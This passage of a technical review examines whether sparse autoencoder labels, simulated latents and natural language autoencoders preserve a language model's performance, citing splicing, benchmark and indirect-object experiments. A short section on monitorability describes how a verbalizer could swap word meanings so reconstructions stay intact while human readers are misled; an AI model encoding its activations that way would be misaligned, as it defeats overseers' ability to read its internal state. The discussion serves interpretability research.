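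Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they less often activated very strongly. To make the comparison fairer, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the unstable latents still raised the loss only modestly, and substantially less than deleting the stable ones.

Stable latents also had better labels, with 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones. Using only the label, GPT-5 predicted whether a latent was stable with 88% accuracy. This suggests that deleting poorly labeled latents may do less damage than deleting equally active ones with good labels. But splitting latents by label quality is different from splitting them by stability. Labels for unstable latents often mention a particular word fragment, and such a label can be accurate enough to pass a threshold.

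The result can be consistent with Delisle and Tan's finding that GPT-2's most important latents rarely reappear in another training run, because that finding concerns only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found that more important latents were slightly more likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled unstable latents at random, so a small sample would probably include few of the highly important ones. A threshold test would remove every latent whose label scores below the threshold, including any that are highly important.

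How much performance is lost can depend heavily on which latents are removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one task, deleting nine selected latents at the end of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting random sets of nine that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, the drop from deleting the selected latents ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points. These latents were selected for their role in the tasks, so the results show that a few latents can be critical, but not whether such latents tend to have good labels.

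A latent with a specific-sounding label can also have a broader role. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for latents that detect grammatical errors in six models. They selected latents that were more active on ungrammatical sentences, deleted them, and compared the results with deleting random sets of the same size. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, deleting 15 selected latents raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while deleting a random set changed it by −0.02. But deleting the selected latents also raised the log-likelihood of the correct sentences by 0.23, so the label "agreement errors" would leave out most of what they do. The random sets matched the selected latents only in number, so part of the difference between them could also come from how active the selected latents were.

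### Good labels without much effect

Some latents have good labels but little effect on the model. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known rules. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. They fixed it at zero, at its largest value and at the negative of that value. In all four examples they report, the model still generated the correct number of expressions, whether that was one or eight. Changing a latent for adjectives also had almost no effect on the mix of words or the grammar of the output.

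Menon and colleagues studied tiny models and changed one latent at a time. If several latents carried the same count, changing one might have no effect even though the model relied on the group. A threshold test would be less vulnerable to this problem because it deletes many latents together.

A physics model gives a similar result with a better control. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), deleting an interpretable latent raised the error in a neutrino's estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for deleting unrelated latents of similar frequency. However, the paper reached the opposite conclusion about how much this group of latents matters for a second output, which estimates uncertainty, so a latent that seems useless by one measure may matter by another.

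A labeled-only run can also hide gaps in a label. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on the word "short", where a more specific latent carries the first-letter information. Deleting the more specific latent no longer had a significant effect after *A is for Absorption* removed the first-letter direction from it. If that latent is labeled only "the word short" and the label passes, the labeled-only run also keeps the first-letter information, although the label doesn't mention it. If the label fails, the run loses that information for this word, even though it keeps a latent labeled "starts with S".

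Adding adjectives to a noun can also change which latents represent the noun. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each noun. In artificial data with a large enough dictionary, the noun's latents stayed active and the adjectives activated more. In real models, some of the noun's latents dropped out, and the changes did not match people's judgments of how much the meaning had changed. This is partly unavoidable in TopK dictionaries, where activating a new latent means turning another off. A run with only labeled latents might therefore represent "shovel" fully in one phrase and only partly in another, depending on which latents replace the ones that drop out and whether their labels passed.

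### How labels pass weak tests

In a typical label test, the latent is active in half of the passages. A scorer using the label might classify 90% of each half correctly. If the latent is active in only one in a thousand passages of ordinary text, more than 99% of the passages the same scorer flags there will be false positives. A label can therefore score well on the test while describing something much broader than the latent.

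*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that latents can have accurate labels even when training did not determine what they respond to. It tested 200 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent. One version kept the encoder fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the activation threshold and the directions the latents write. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7, meaning that a scorer using the label classified more than 70 of the 100 passages correctly. A scorer guessing at random would do that for fewer than one latent in 20,000, so these labels do describe patterns in the text.

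Another version started each latent at a random direction and let it turn by at most 37 degrees. Its labels averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. This version was only partly random, because its encoder was trained without this limit and a 37-degree turn is enough to give each direction a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a useful one. The version with the fixed encoder therefore gives a better estimate of how often labels pass without learned activation patterns.

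*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomizes the language model itself. Dictionaries trained on the random models got label scores similar to those from a trained model. Their latents tended to be active on one or a few tokens. This helps explain the scores, because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. "Active on the word *bank*" can be an accurate label even in a network that has learned nothing. According to the paper, loss recovered is meaningless for these models because their loss is very poor with or without the dictionary.

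A stricter test would check whether a label predicts where deleting a latent matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for single weights. A language model wrote a short rule $f$ for when a weight matters, and they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_{\text{deleted}} - \text{CE}_0}$$

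where $\text{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, and $\text{CE}_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. A rule had to recover at least 75% of the damage and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply also had to recover no more than 25%. The table shows the percentage of weights with a rule that passed.

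| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70M, the pass rate on the original text was 30 times the reliable pass rate. Single weights usually have tiny effects, which makes their scores noisy, so latents might do better. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that changing the model that wrote the rules could shift the pass rate by about 30 percentage points, though the four models kept the same order.

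These results affect what a low labeled-only loss is evidence for. Suppose the invented dictionary has a labeled-only loss of 3.30 nats, and a dictionary with a random encoder has a loss of 3.80 with the same threshold and the same share of activity kept. The 0.50-nat difference would be evidence that training found more useful latents. If the random version's loss were 3.32, the 3.30 would show mainly that many describable patterns in the text can carry the information the model needs. The labels could still be accurate, but the low loss would be little evidence that they name the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that its slightly adjustable version closely matched, and sometimes beat, a standard type of fully trained dictionary on loss, so the gap could be small.

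## What is lost when latents are computed from their labels?

In a simulated run, a program predicts each latent's activation from its label and the text, without the encoder. The label therefore has to be accurate for the many tokens where the latent is inactive as well as the few where it is active. OpenAI tried this on GPT-2 small in 2024, and Paulo and Belrose tried it on Pythia 160M in January 2025. In the Pythia experiment, simulating every latent in one layer's transcoder raised the loss about as much as deleting the layer's output.

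### Labels that are too broad

Many labels are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" still scored high, because the scoring method mostly rewarded finding the cases where the latent is active. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that responds to code in the programming language Dart, but Neuronpedia labels the latent as web development instructions. Passages written to fit that label did not activate the latent at all. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

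Three measures separate the ways a label can fail:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of a latent's active tokens that the label correctly predicts.
- Specificity is the share of its inactive tokens that the label correctly predicts.
- Precision is the share of the predicted active tokens on which the latent really is active.

The "stop" label has perfect sensitivity but poor precision. The poor precision does no harm in a labeled-only run, because the encoder still activates the latent only when "stop" follows "don't" or "can't". A simulated run would add the latent's direction to the residual stream at every "stop".

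### Token patterns on GPT-2 small

Having GPT-4 predict activations on enough text to measure precision is extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph (N2G). It describes a latent with short token patterns instead of English:

1. Take up to 16 random passages in which the latent is active.
2. Shorten each one from the left to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
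3. Replace tokens in that ending with padding. If the latent stays active without a token, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Add padding at the start to check whether the latent depends on the position in the passage.
5. Combine the patterns into a tree. New text that matches a branch gets the predicted activation stored there.

For the feature above, the patterns would be "don't stop" and "can't stop". Descriptions like these vary widely in quality. One latent's patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, while another's had a precision of 6% and a recall of 5%.

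Gao and colleagues then rescaled each latent's predictions. If $s$ is the simulated activation and $a$ the true one, they multiplied $s$ by

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

where $E$ is an average over a training set of tokens. This is the value of $c$ that minimizes the average of $(a - cs)^2$. It also limits the damage from imprecise patterns. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 whenever it is active, and every match gets a simulated value of 1. Then $c$ is the average true activation on matching tokens. With 97% precision, each match produces an activation of 9.7. With 6% precision, it produces 0.6, so a bad description adds only a little of the latent's direction in the wrong places.

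When the latents at layer 8 were simulated in this way, GPT-2 small predicted text better than with a baseline that explains only bigrams, which are pairs of neighboring tokens. Gao and colleagues describe the result only by this comparison, and the baseline is weak because it uses nothing earlier than the current token. The loss was lower for dictionaries with more latents in total and fewer active on each token.

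Increasing the number of active latents makes the reconstruction more accurate, which reduces the loss from dropping the error term in the spliced run. But it also makes token patterns worse at describing each latent. A dictionary that does well in the spliced run may therefore do badly in the simulated one, so a tester who reports both losses needs to use the same dictionary for both.

N2G can express only simple patterns. To represent a latent for a subject such as medieval history, it would need a list of every phrase that might indicate the subject. An English label can describe such a latent in a few words, but a program then has to determine which tokens the label applies to.

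### Rewriting one layer of Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose tested English labels. They trained a skip transcoder on the MLP in Pythia 160M's sixth layer, using 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, 32 of which are active on each token. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with no skip term on the residual stream at the same layer, and labeled the latents of both.

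Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, was the simulator that rated each latent's activity. Its prompt included a warning that most tokens should have no relation to the label. Paulo and Belrose calculated an expected rating from the probabilities Llama assigned to the possible ratings. They then adjusted these expected ratings to a realistic range and used TopK to keep only the largest values before decoding.

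Each passage required 32,768 ratings, one for every latent. The 10,000 passages for the transcoder therefore took about 327 million ratings, even though Paulo and Belrose simulated only the last token of each. Simulating every position of a single 2,049-token passage, the length they used to train the transcoder, would take 67 million. Simulating only the last token probably makes the result look better than simulating every position would, since later layers could still use unsimulated activations at all earlier positions.

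They compared the losses with those of Pythia checkpoints, a method that tends to overstate the equivalent compute.

| What the later layers receive | Checkpoint with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder output with true activations | 25% of the training text |
| Transcoder output with every latent simulated | 10–15% |
| Zeros in place of the MLP's output | About the same as full simulation |
| Simulated latents without the adjustment to a realistic range | Barely trained |
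| Residual-stream autoencoder with true activations | 10% |

Nearly all of the 10–15% of Pythia's performance that remained in the second row came from the rest of the model, which ran unchanged, rather than from the labels. According to Paulo and Belrose, a predictor that ignored the labels and treated every latent as inactive would have only a slightly higher loss.

They also simulated only part of the dictionary and left the other latents at their true activations. Simulating the latents with the best detection scores did about as much damage as setting the same share of latents to zero. Simulating randomly chosen latents did more damage than zeroing. Better labels therefore seem to help, although the two sets may also have differed in how often their latents are active.

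With the autoencoder, simulation was again about as harmful as zeroing. This is worse than the MLP result, since zeroing the residual stream usually does much more damage than zeroing the MLP. But Paulo and Belrose used only 1,000 passages for this part, which also made the adjustment of the ratings less reliable.

These comparisons are approximate because the checkpoints' losses on this sample of text did not fall steadily over training. Paulo and Belrose also plot the median absolute change in loss, because a few passages have very large changes. This measure counts a fall of 0.1 nats the same as a rise of 0.1 nats, so the plotted values are not comparable with an average extra loss, such as the 0.159 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for splicing a residual-stream dictionary into the same model.

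### How specific a label has to be

Paulo and Belrose blame the poor results mainly on low specificity. On each token, 32,736 latents should be inactive, so even a small drop in specificity means many latents are wrongly predicted as active. The table assumes that the simulator finds all 32 active latents.

| Specificity | Latents wrongly active | Share of active latents that are correct |
|---|---|---|
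| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of only around 80%. At that rate, the labels would turn on about a fifth of the dictionary at every token. For even half of the latents they turn on to be correct, the labels would need to be wrong on no more than one in a thousand of the tokens where a latent is inactive.

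Labels can pass the usual tests without coming close to this standard. Paulo and Belrose scored their labels on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. A label with 99% specificity produces ten times as many false positives as one with 99.9%, but on 100 inactive passages the averages would be only 1 and 0.1, a difference too small to detect reliably. Labels with higher detection scores did tend to have higher sensitivity and specificity, so the test has some value for ranking labels.

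TopK alone cannot fix the problem. It cuts the number of active latents back to 32 by keeping the highest predictions, but with thousands of candidates, most of those are likely to be wrong.

### What quantile normalization gains and costs

Llama's raw ratings predicted high activations far too often, in some ranges by several orders of magnitude. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalization, which replaces each prediction with the true activation of the same rank. If $F_{\text{pred}}(s)$ is the share of a latent's predictions that are no higher than $s$, and $F_{\text{true}}$ is the same function for its true activations, the adjusted prediction is

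$$\hat{a} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

A latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens keeps only the top 0.1% of its predictions, and the rest become zero. Each remaining prediction is replaced with the true activation of the same rank.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. A latent is active on ten of 10,000 tokens. Llama detects nine of the ten, but its specificity is 80%, so it also flags 1,998 inactive tokens. Normalization keeps only the ten highest predictions, four of which are correct in this example.

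| | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens detected | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Inactive tokens wrongly flagged | 1,998 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99.94% |

The label contributes little to the improvement in specificity. Choosing ten tokens at random would also give a specificity of at least 99.9%, because at most ten tokens could be false positives. The label provides the ranking, which determines how many of the ten are right. Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern. Normalization removed a large share of the false positives and saved some of the model's performance, but it also set many correct predictions to zero.

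The method needs a large sample. Paulo and Belrose had 10 million tokens for the true activations but only 10,000 predictions per latent, and the loss became much worse when they reduced the predictions to 1,000. An average latent in their transcoder is active on about one token in 1,000, so the cut-off between active and inactive depends on about ten predictions in a sample of 10,000 and about one in a sample of 1,000.

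In another version, they took the true activations from the evaluation passages instead of the larger sample. The loss improved substantially, and the simulated model did better than one with the MLP zeroed. They expect that 100,000 predictions per latent would produce a similar improvement without this step, but they did not have the budget to check. The adjustment in this version depends on the true activations in the test text, so the better result is not a pure test of the labels. For instance, if a rare latent is never active in those passages, normalization sets all its predictions to zero, no matter how bad its label is.

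### Why simulation can be worse than deletion

Part of the damage may come from quantile normalization, which gives every surviving prediction a realistic strength, even if the prediction is probably wrong. The rescaling that Gao and colleagues used shrinks such predictions.

The difference can be calculated for a single latent. Let $r$ measure the agreement between predicted and true activations:

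$$r = \frac{E[\hat{a}a]}{\sqrt{E[\hat{a}^2]\,E[a^2]}}$$

For a latent that is rarely active, $r$ is close to the ordinary correlation. Deleting the latent leaves an average squared error of $E[a^2]$. Quantile normalization makes the predictions' distribution match the true one, so $E[\hat{a}^2] = E[a^2]$, and the error is

$$E[(a-\hat{a})^2] = 2(1-r)\,E[a^2]$$

This error is smaller than the error from deletion only if $r$ is above 0.5. With the best rescaling, the error is $(1-r^2)\,E[a^2]$, which is never larger than the deletion error. The table gives the errors as multiples of $E[a^2]$.

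| Agreement $r$ | Quantile-normalized | Rescaled | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.47 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |

The middle row uses a correlation of 0.47, the average simulation score of a similar transcoder for Pythia 160M. At that level, using quantile-normalized predictions is slightly worse than using none, similar to what Paulo and Belrose found. The match could be a coincidence, because the scores came from other passages and another simulator, a latent has more chances to be wrongly active in ordinary text, and squared error doesn't determine the loss. The experiment also applied TopK after normalization.

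Still, the calculation suggests that the same labels could have done better than deletion with a more conservative scale. The resulting activation would be less realistic, with many latents slightly active instead of 32 strongly active. Nobody seems to have compared the two adjustments on the same labels.

### More specific labels

Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so it has to describe how they differ. Later work has tried other ways to make labels more precise. *SAEExplainer* trains the explainer using the activations its labels produce, and in the two cases above it correctly identified Dart and the film titles. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a structured language instead of free English. One of its measures checks whether passages written to match a label activate the latent more than an equal number of random passages. This catches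 labels that are badly wrong, but measuring a specificity of 99.9% requires thousands of inactive examples.

No one appears to have published a simulated run with these newer labels. The January 2025 result therefore applies to single-sentence labels and an 8-billion-parameter simulator, both easy to improve on by late 2026. A stronger simulator could apply the same label more consistently, but it could not recover a distinction that the label leaves out.

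### A text description of each activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model's activations in English without using a dictionary. They train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from that description.

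The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gets the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4 of variance explained. On this scale, 0 is as good as always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

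A natural language autoencoder's verbalizer receives each token's activation and writes a new description of it, whereas a simulated run has to predict activations on new text from labels written once. The autoencoder therefore measures how much of an activation English text can carry, not whether a fixed set of labels can replace the encoder. It avoids the specificity problem because it doesn't require predicting which of 32,768 latents are inactive.

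The descriptions can affect what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. They also found little sign of a hidden code in the descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained.

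### Useful descriptions with false details

Many details in these descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage does not mention. General claims about the subject were more often correct than specific ones.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested released autoencoders for four open models. Using only the autoencoders' descriptions, another language model could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the passage contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The test checks claims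 only against the passage, so it can count a correct statement about the model's predictions as unsupported.

When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor has to make a single prediction, and the best prediction is the average direction of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which still average to zero, so the prediction doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

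Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", a description that rules out "up" now helps. The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted and, in parentheses, the accuracy at identifying properties of the passage.

| Model | Ordinary method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
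|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 (79.7) | 71.9 (80.3) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 (84.2) | 60.8 (83.8) |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 (77.5) | 72.8 (78.4) |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims with about the same accuracy, but most of its claims still lack support in the passage. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded true claims during a short final stage of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that, late in training, descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations became less informative about how the model solves math problems, even while reconstruction was still improving.

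A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a reader would learn the truth from the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. If the verbalizer consistently swaps the meanings of words and the reconstructor swaps them back, every reconstruction is unchanged, but a person reading the text is misled.

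Denamganaï also tested readers directly by having a language model rank a true account of a conversation against versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the reader scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B with the descriptions, compared with 92–100% with the transcript.

### Variance explained is not downstream loss

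Nobody appears to have published the next-token loss of a model running on these reconstructions. In their closest test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at one token with a reconstruction from the edited "mouse" description. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme, but Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse" when they made the replacement at the layer where earlier work had located its planning. The test covered one token in one poem and measured whether the edit worked, not how much performance survived.

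Dictionary research usually reports variance explained separately from how well the model performs on the reconstruction. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, reports variance explained, then splices in the reconstruction and measures cross-entropy and KL divergence. The same procedure would work for a natural language autoencoder with one change. The ordinary version discards the activation's length, so the tester would have to copy it from the original activation and report it as an unlabeled part, like a transcoder's skip term.

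A score of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and the missing part could be what the later layers need. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method using Qwen3-8B. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations, and 95.7% of them were closer to their own original than to any of 999 others. But when the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. The activations did contain information about the answer, since a linear probe could read its first digit every time for problems of medium difficulty. Replacing the activation with such a reconstruction could ruin the answer even if losing the digit barely changed the variance explained.

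The missing measurement would be feasible. Delisle and Tan used about 18,000 predictions per model to measure how much splicing reduces performance. With up to 500 tokens of description for each activation, a test of that size would generate at most 9 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million separate predictions.

The result would be harder to interpret because a description can quote the passage. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, so it could recompute the activation from an accurate quotation even if the description didn't explain what the activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quotation, but not enough to dominate, and they trained on passages too long to quote in full. In a test on 64-token passages, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4, a description could contain the whole text. A low loss would then not be evidence that the description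 explained the model's internal state. Removing quotations before reconstruction and measuring the rise in loss would show how much of the performance depended on them.

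## Which abilities suffer when the average loss rises?

An extra loss of 0.12 nats per token could mean that a model predicts every token slightly worse. It could also mean that the model predicts nearly all tokens as well as before and a few of them very badly. Over 1,000 tokens, the average is the same:

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | 1,000 | 20 |
| Extra loss on each affected token (nats) | 0.12 | 6 |
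| Average extra loss (nats) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New probability of a correct token that had 50% | 44% | 0.12% |

In the evenly spread case, the correct token usually remains the most probable, so a model that always picks the most probable token may write almost the same text as before. Long answers suffer more if the model samples its tokens at random. If each token of a ten-token answer had a 90% chance of being right before the loss rose, the chance of getting the whole answer right falls from 35% to about 10%.

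When the rise in loss is concentrated in 20 tokens, the abilities that suffer depend on which tokens those are. If they are drug names or the results of calculations, the model still writes fluently but can't answer questions that require them.

Sorting the tokens by how much their loss rises would show whether the extra loss is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens. The worst 2% of tokens would account for 2% of the extra loss if it were spread evenly, and all of it if it were confined to them. Few splicing experiments seem to report this. The nearest result comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared token losses before and after adapting a model to its dictionary. Most of the improvement came from decreases of roughly 0.01 to 1 nat on many tokens, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens. The extra loss that adaptation removes therefore seems to be widely spread, but what remains could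 still be concentrated.

Testing a model on tasks shows more directly than average loss which abilities it keeps. Nobody appears to have published benchmark scores for a language model running only on the labeled latents of a learned dictionary. The results below come from runs that keep every latent and delete only the error term, except for one result that uses a dictionary built by hand.

### Benchmark scores

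Chen and colleagues tested three Gemma 2 models on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, with and without a dictionary spliced in. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

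| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA (one correct choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 → 44.2 | 55.0 → 50.9 | 24.1 → 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 → 64.2 | 61.2 → 58.3 | 30.5 → 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 → 70.9 | 65.3 → 61.0 | 33.8 → 30.2 |

The standard errors are about 0.4 points for MMLU, 0.5 for HellaSwag and 1.6 for TruthfulQA, so the TruthfulQA results could be partly noise. The other drops are real but moderate. The 9B model with its dictionary still scored much higher on MMLU than the unmodified 2B model.

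Guessing gives 25% on both MMLU and HellaSwag, so losses are better measured as a share of the accuracy above 25%. From smallest to largest, the models lost 21%, 13% and 3% of that accuracy on MMLU, and 14%, 8% and 11% on HellaSwag. MMLU requires more specialist knowledge, so it should suffer more if splicing removes rare knowledge first. It did in the two smaller models, but not in the largest. However, a collapse in two or three of MMLU's 57 subjects would barely change the average.

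Adapting the model to the dictionary recovered 26–33% of the drop on MMLU and 29–45% of the drop on HellaSwag. Some of this recovery may come from the additional training, because the adapted 2B model also scored higher than the original when both ran without a dictionary.

### Several layers at once

Most published results for several layers are losses, not benchmark scores. With five dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of almost 10 nats before adaptation, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. A model with a loss that high is unlikely to beat guessing on any benchmark.

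Other dictionaries do far less damage. In *ReSAE*, each later dictionary learns only the part of the activation that a linear map can't predict from the previous chosen layer. Replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 nats in the best case. But each dictionary in this run received activations from the original model, so the result excludes errors that build up from one splice to the next. Replacement did more damage when those errors were included.

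A dictionary can also score well on loss recovered and still make the model fail completely at a task. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested dictionaries on a model that answers questions about images. Their loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, was fairly close to that of dictionaries for text-only models. Replacing activations with reconstructions only at image tokens lowered accuracy on the questions slightly. When every token was replaced, including those of the question, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. Loss recovered was measured on a dataset of images and descriptions, so part of the discrepancy may come from the questions being a different kind of text.

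### Choosing the right name

Indirect object identification is one task that researchers understand well enough to check what a dictionary leaves out. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice and where. Others use this information to direct the attention of a final group of heads away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output.

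Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, spliced dictionaries into whole groups of these heads. They measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the untouched model. This makes Mary about 27 times as likely as John. With $D(\cdot)$ for the average difference after a replacement, the first score is

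$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D(\hat{x})}{D(x)}$$

A sufficiency of 1 means that the reconstruction preserves the model's full preference for the right name.

A second score, necessity, tests the error term. Makelov and colleagues replaced each activation with its average over the task's sentences plus the error term, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the dictionary captures everything the task needs, this should reduce performance as much as using the average alone. If the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, the error term must contain useful information about the names.

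Dictionaries trained on sentences from this task did well on both scores, while those trained on general web text did badly. O'Neill and colleagues summarize the drop in performance as 10% for the task-trained dictionaries and 40% for the web-trained ones. If the 40% refers to the log-probability difference, Mary would still be about seven times as likely as John, so GPT-2 could complete most of the sentences correctly despite losing much of its margin.

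This task uses common names in simple sentences, so it needs no rare knowledge. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the general dictionaries did badly because their training text didn't match the task well. A dictionary can reconstruct a familiar concept poorly if the particular computation is uncommon in ordinary text.

They also built a dictionary by hand, in which every direction has a known meaning. It reconstructs each activation from the overall average and three directions:

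$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the overall average. The order direction represents which name comes first. This dictionary did well on both scores, and its result is probably the closest published one to running a task on labeled parts only. But the labels came from earlier research on how GPT-2 performs this task, and the sentences all follow a few templates. The unlabeled average $\bar{x}$ supplies everything the sentences have in common, such as the grammar. This success would be hard to repeat on open-ended text, where nobody has a list of the relevant attributes.

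Makelov and colleagues also tested whether they could change the name or word order stored in an activation by removing one learned latent and adding another. They either searched all active latents for the best pair or used labels to choose the latents whose activity best matched the attribute they wanted to change. With dictionaries trained on the task, the newer designs, especially TopK, worked about as well as the handmade dictionary, particularly when the search ignored the labels. The rest of the activation stayed in place, so the test measures how well the latents can control the answer, not whether the model could produce it using only those latents.

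### Does specialist knowledge go first?

Training a dictionary on general text favors common concepts over rare ones, because it minimizes the average error, and a latent that is useful on one token in a million barely changes that average. O'Neill and colleagues give an example from research on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but its largest dictionary, with about 34 million latents, had latents for only around 60% of them. This doesn't show that the spliced model would be unable to list the rest, since they may still be represented in the error term or in combinations of other latents.

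Dictionaries also tend to work less well on unfamiliar text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that such text activates more latents and often has a larger reconstruction error. One of the dictionaries it used was trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on chat conversations.

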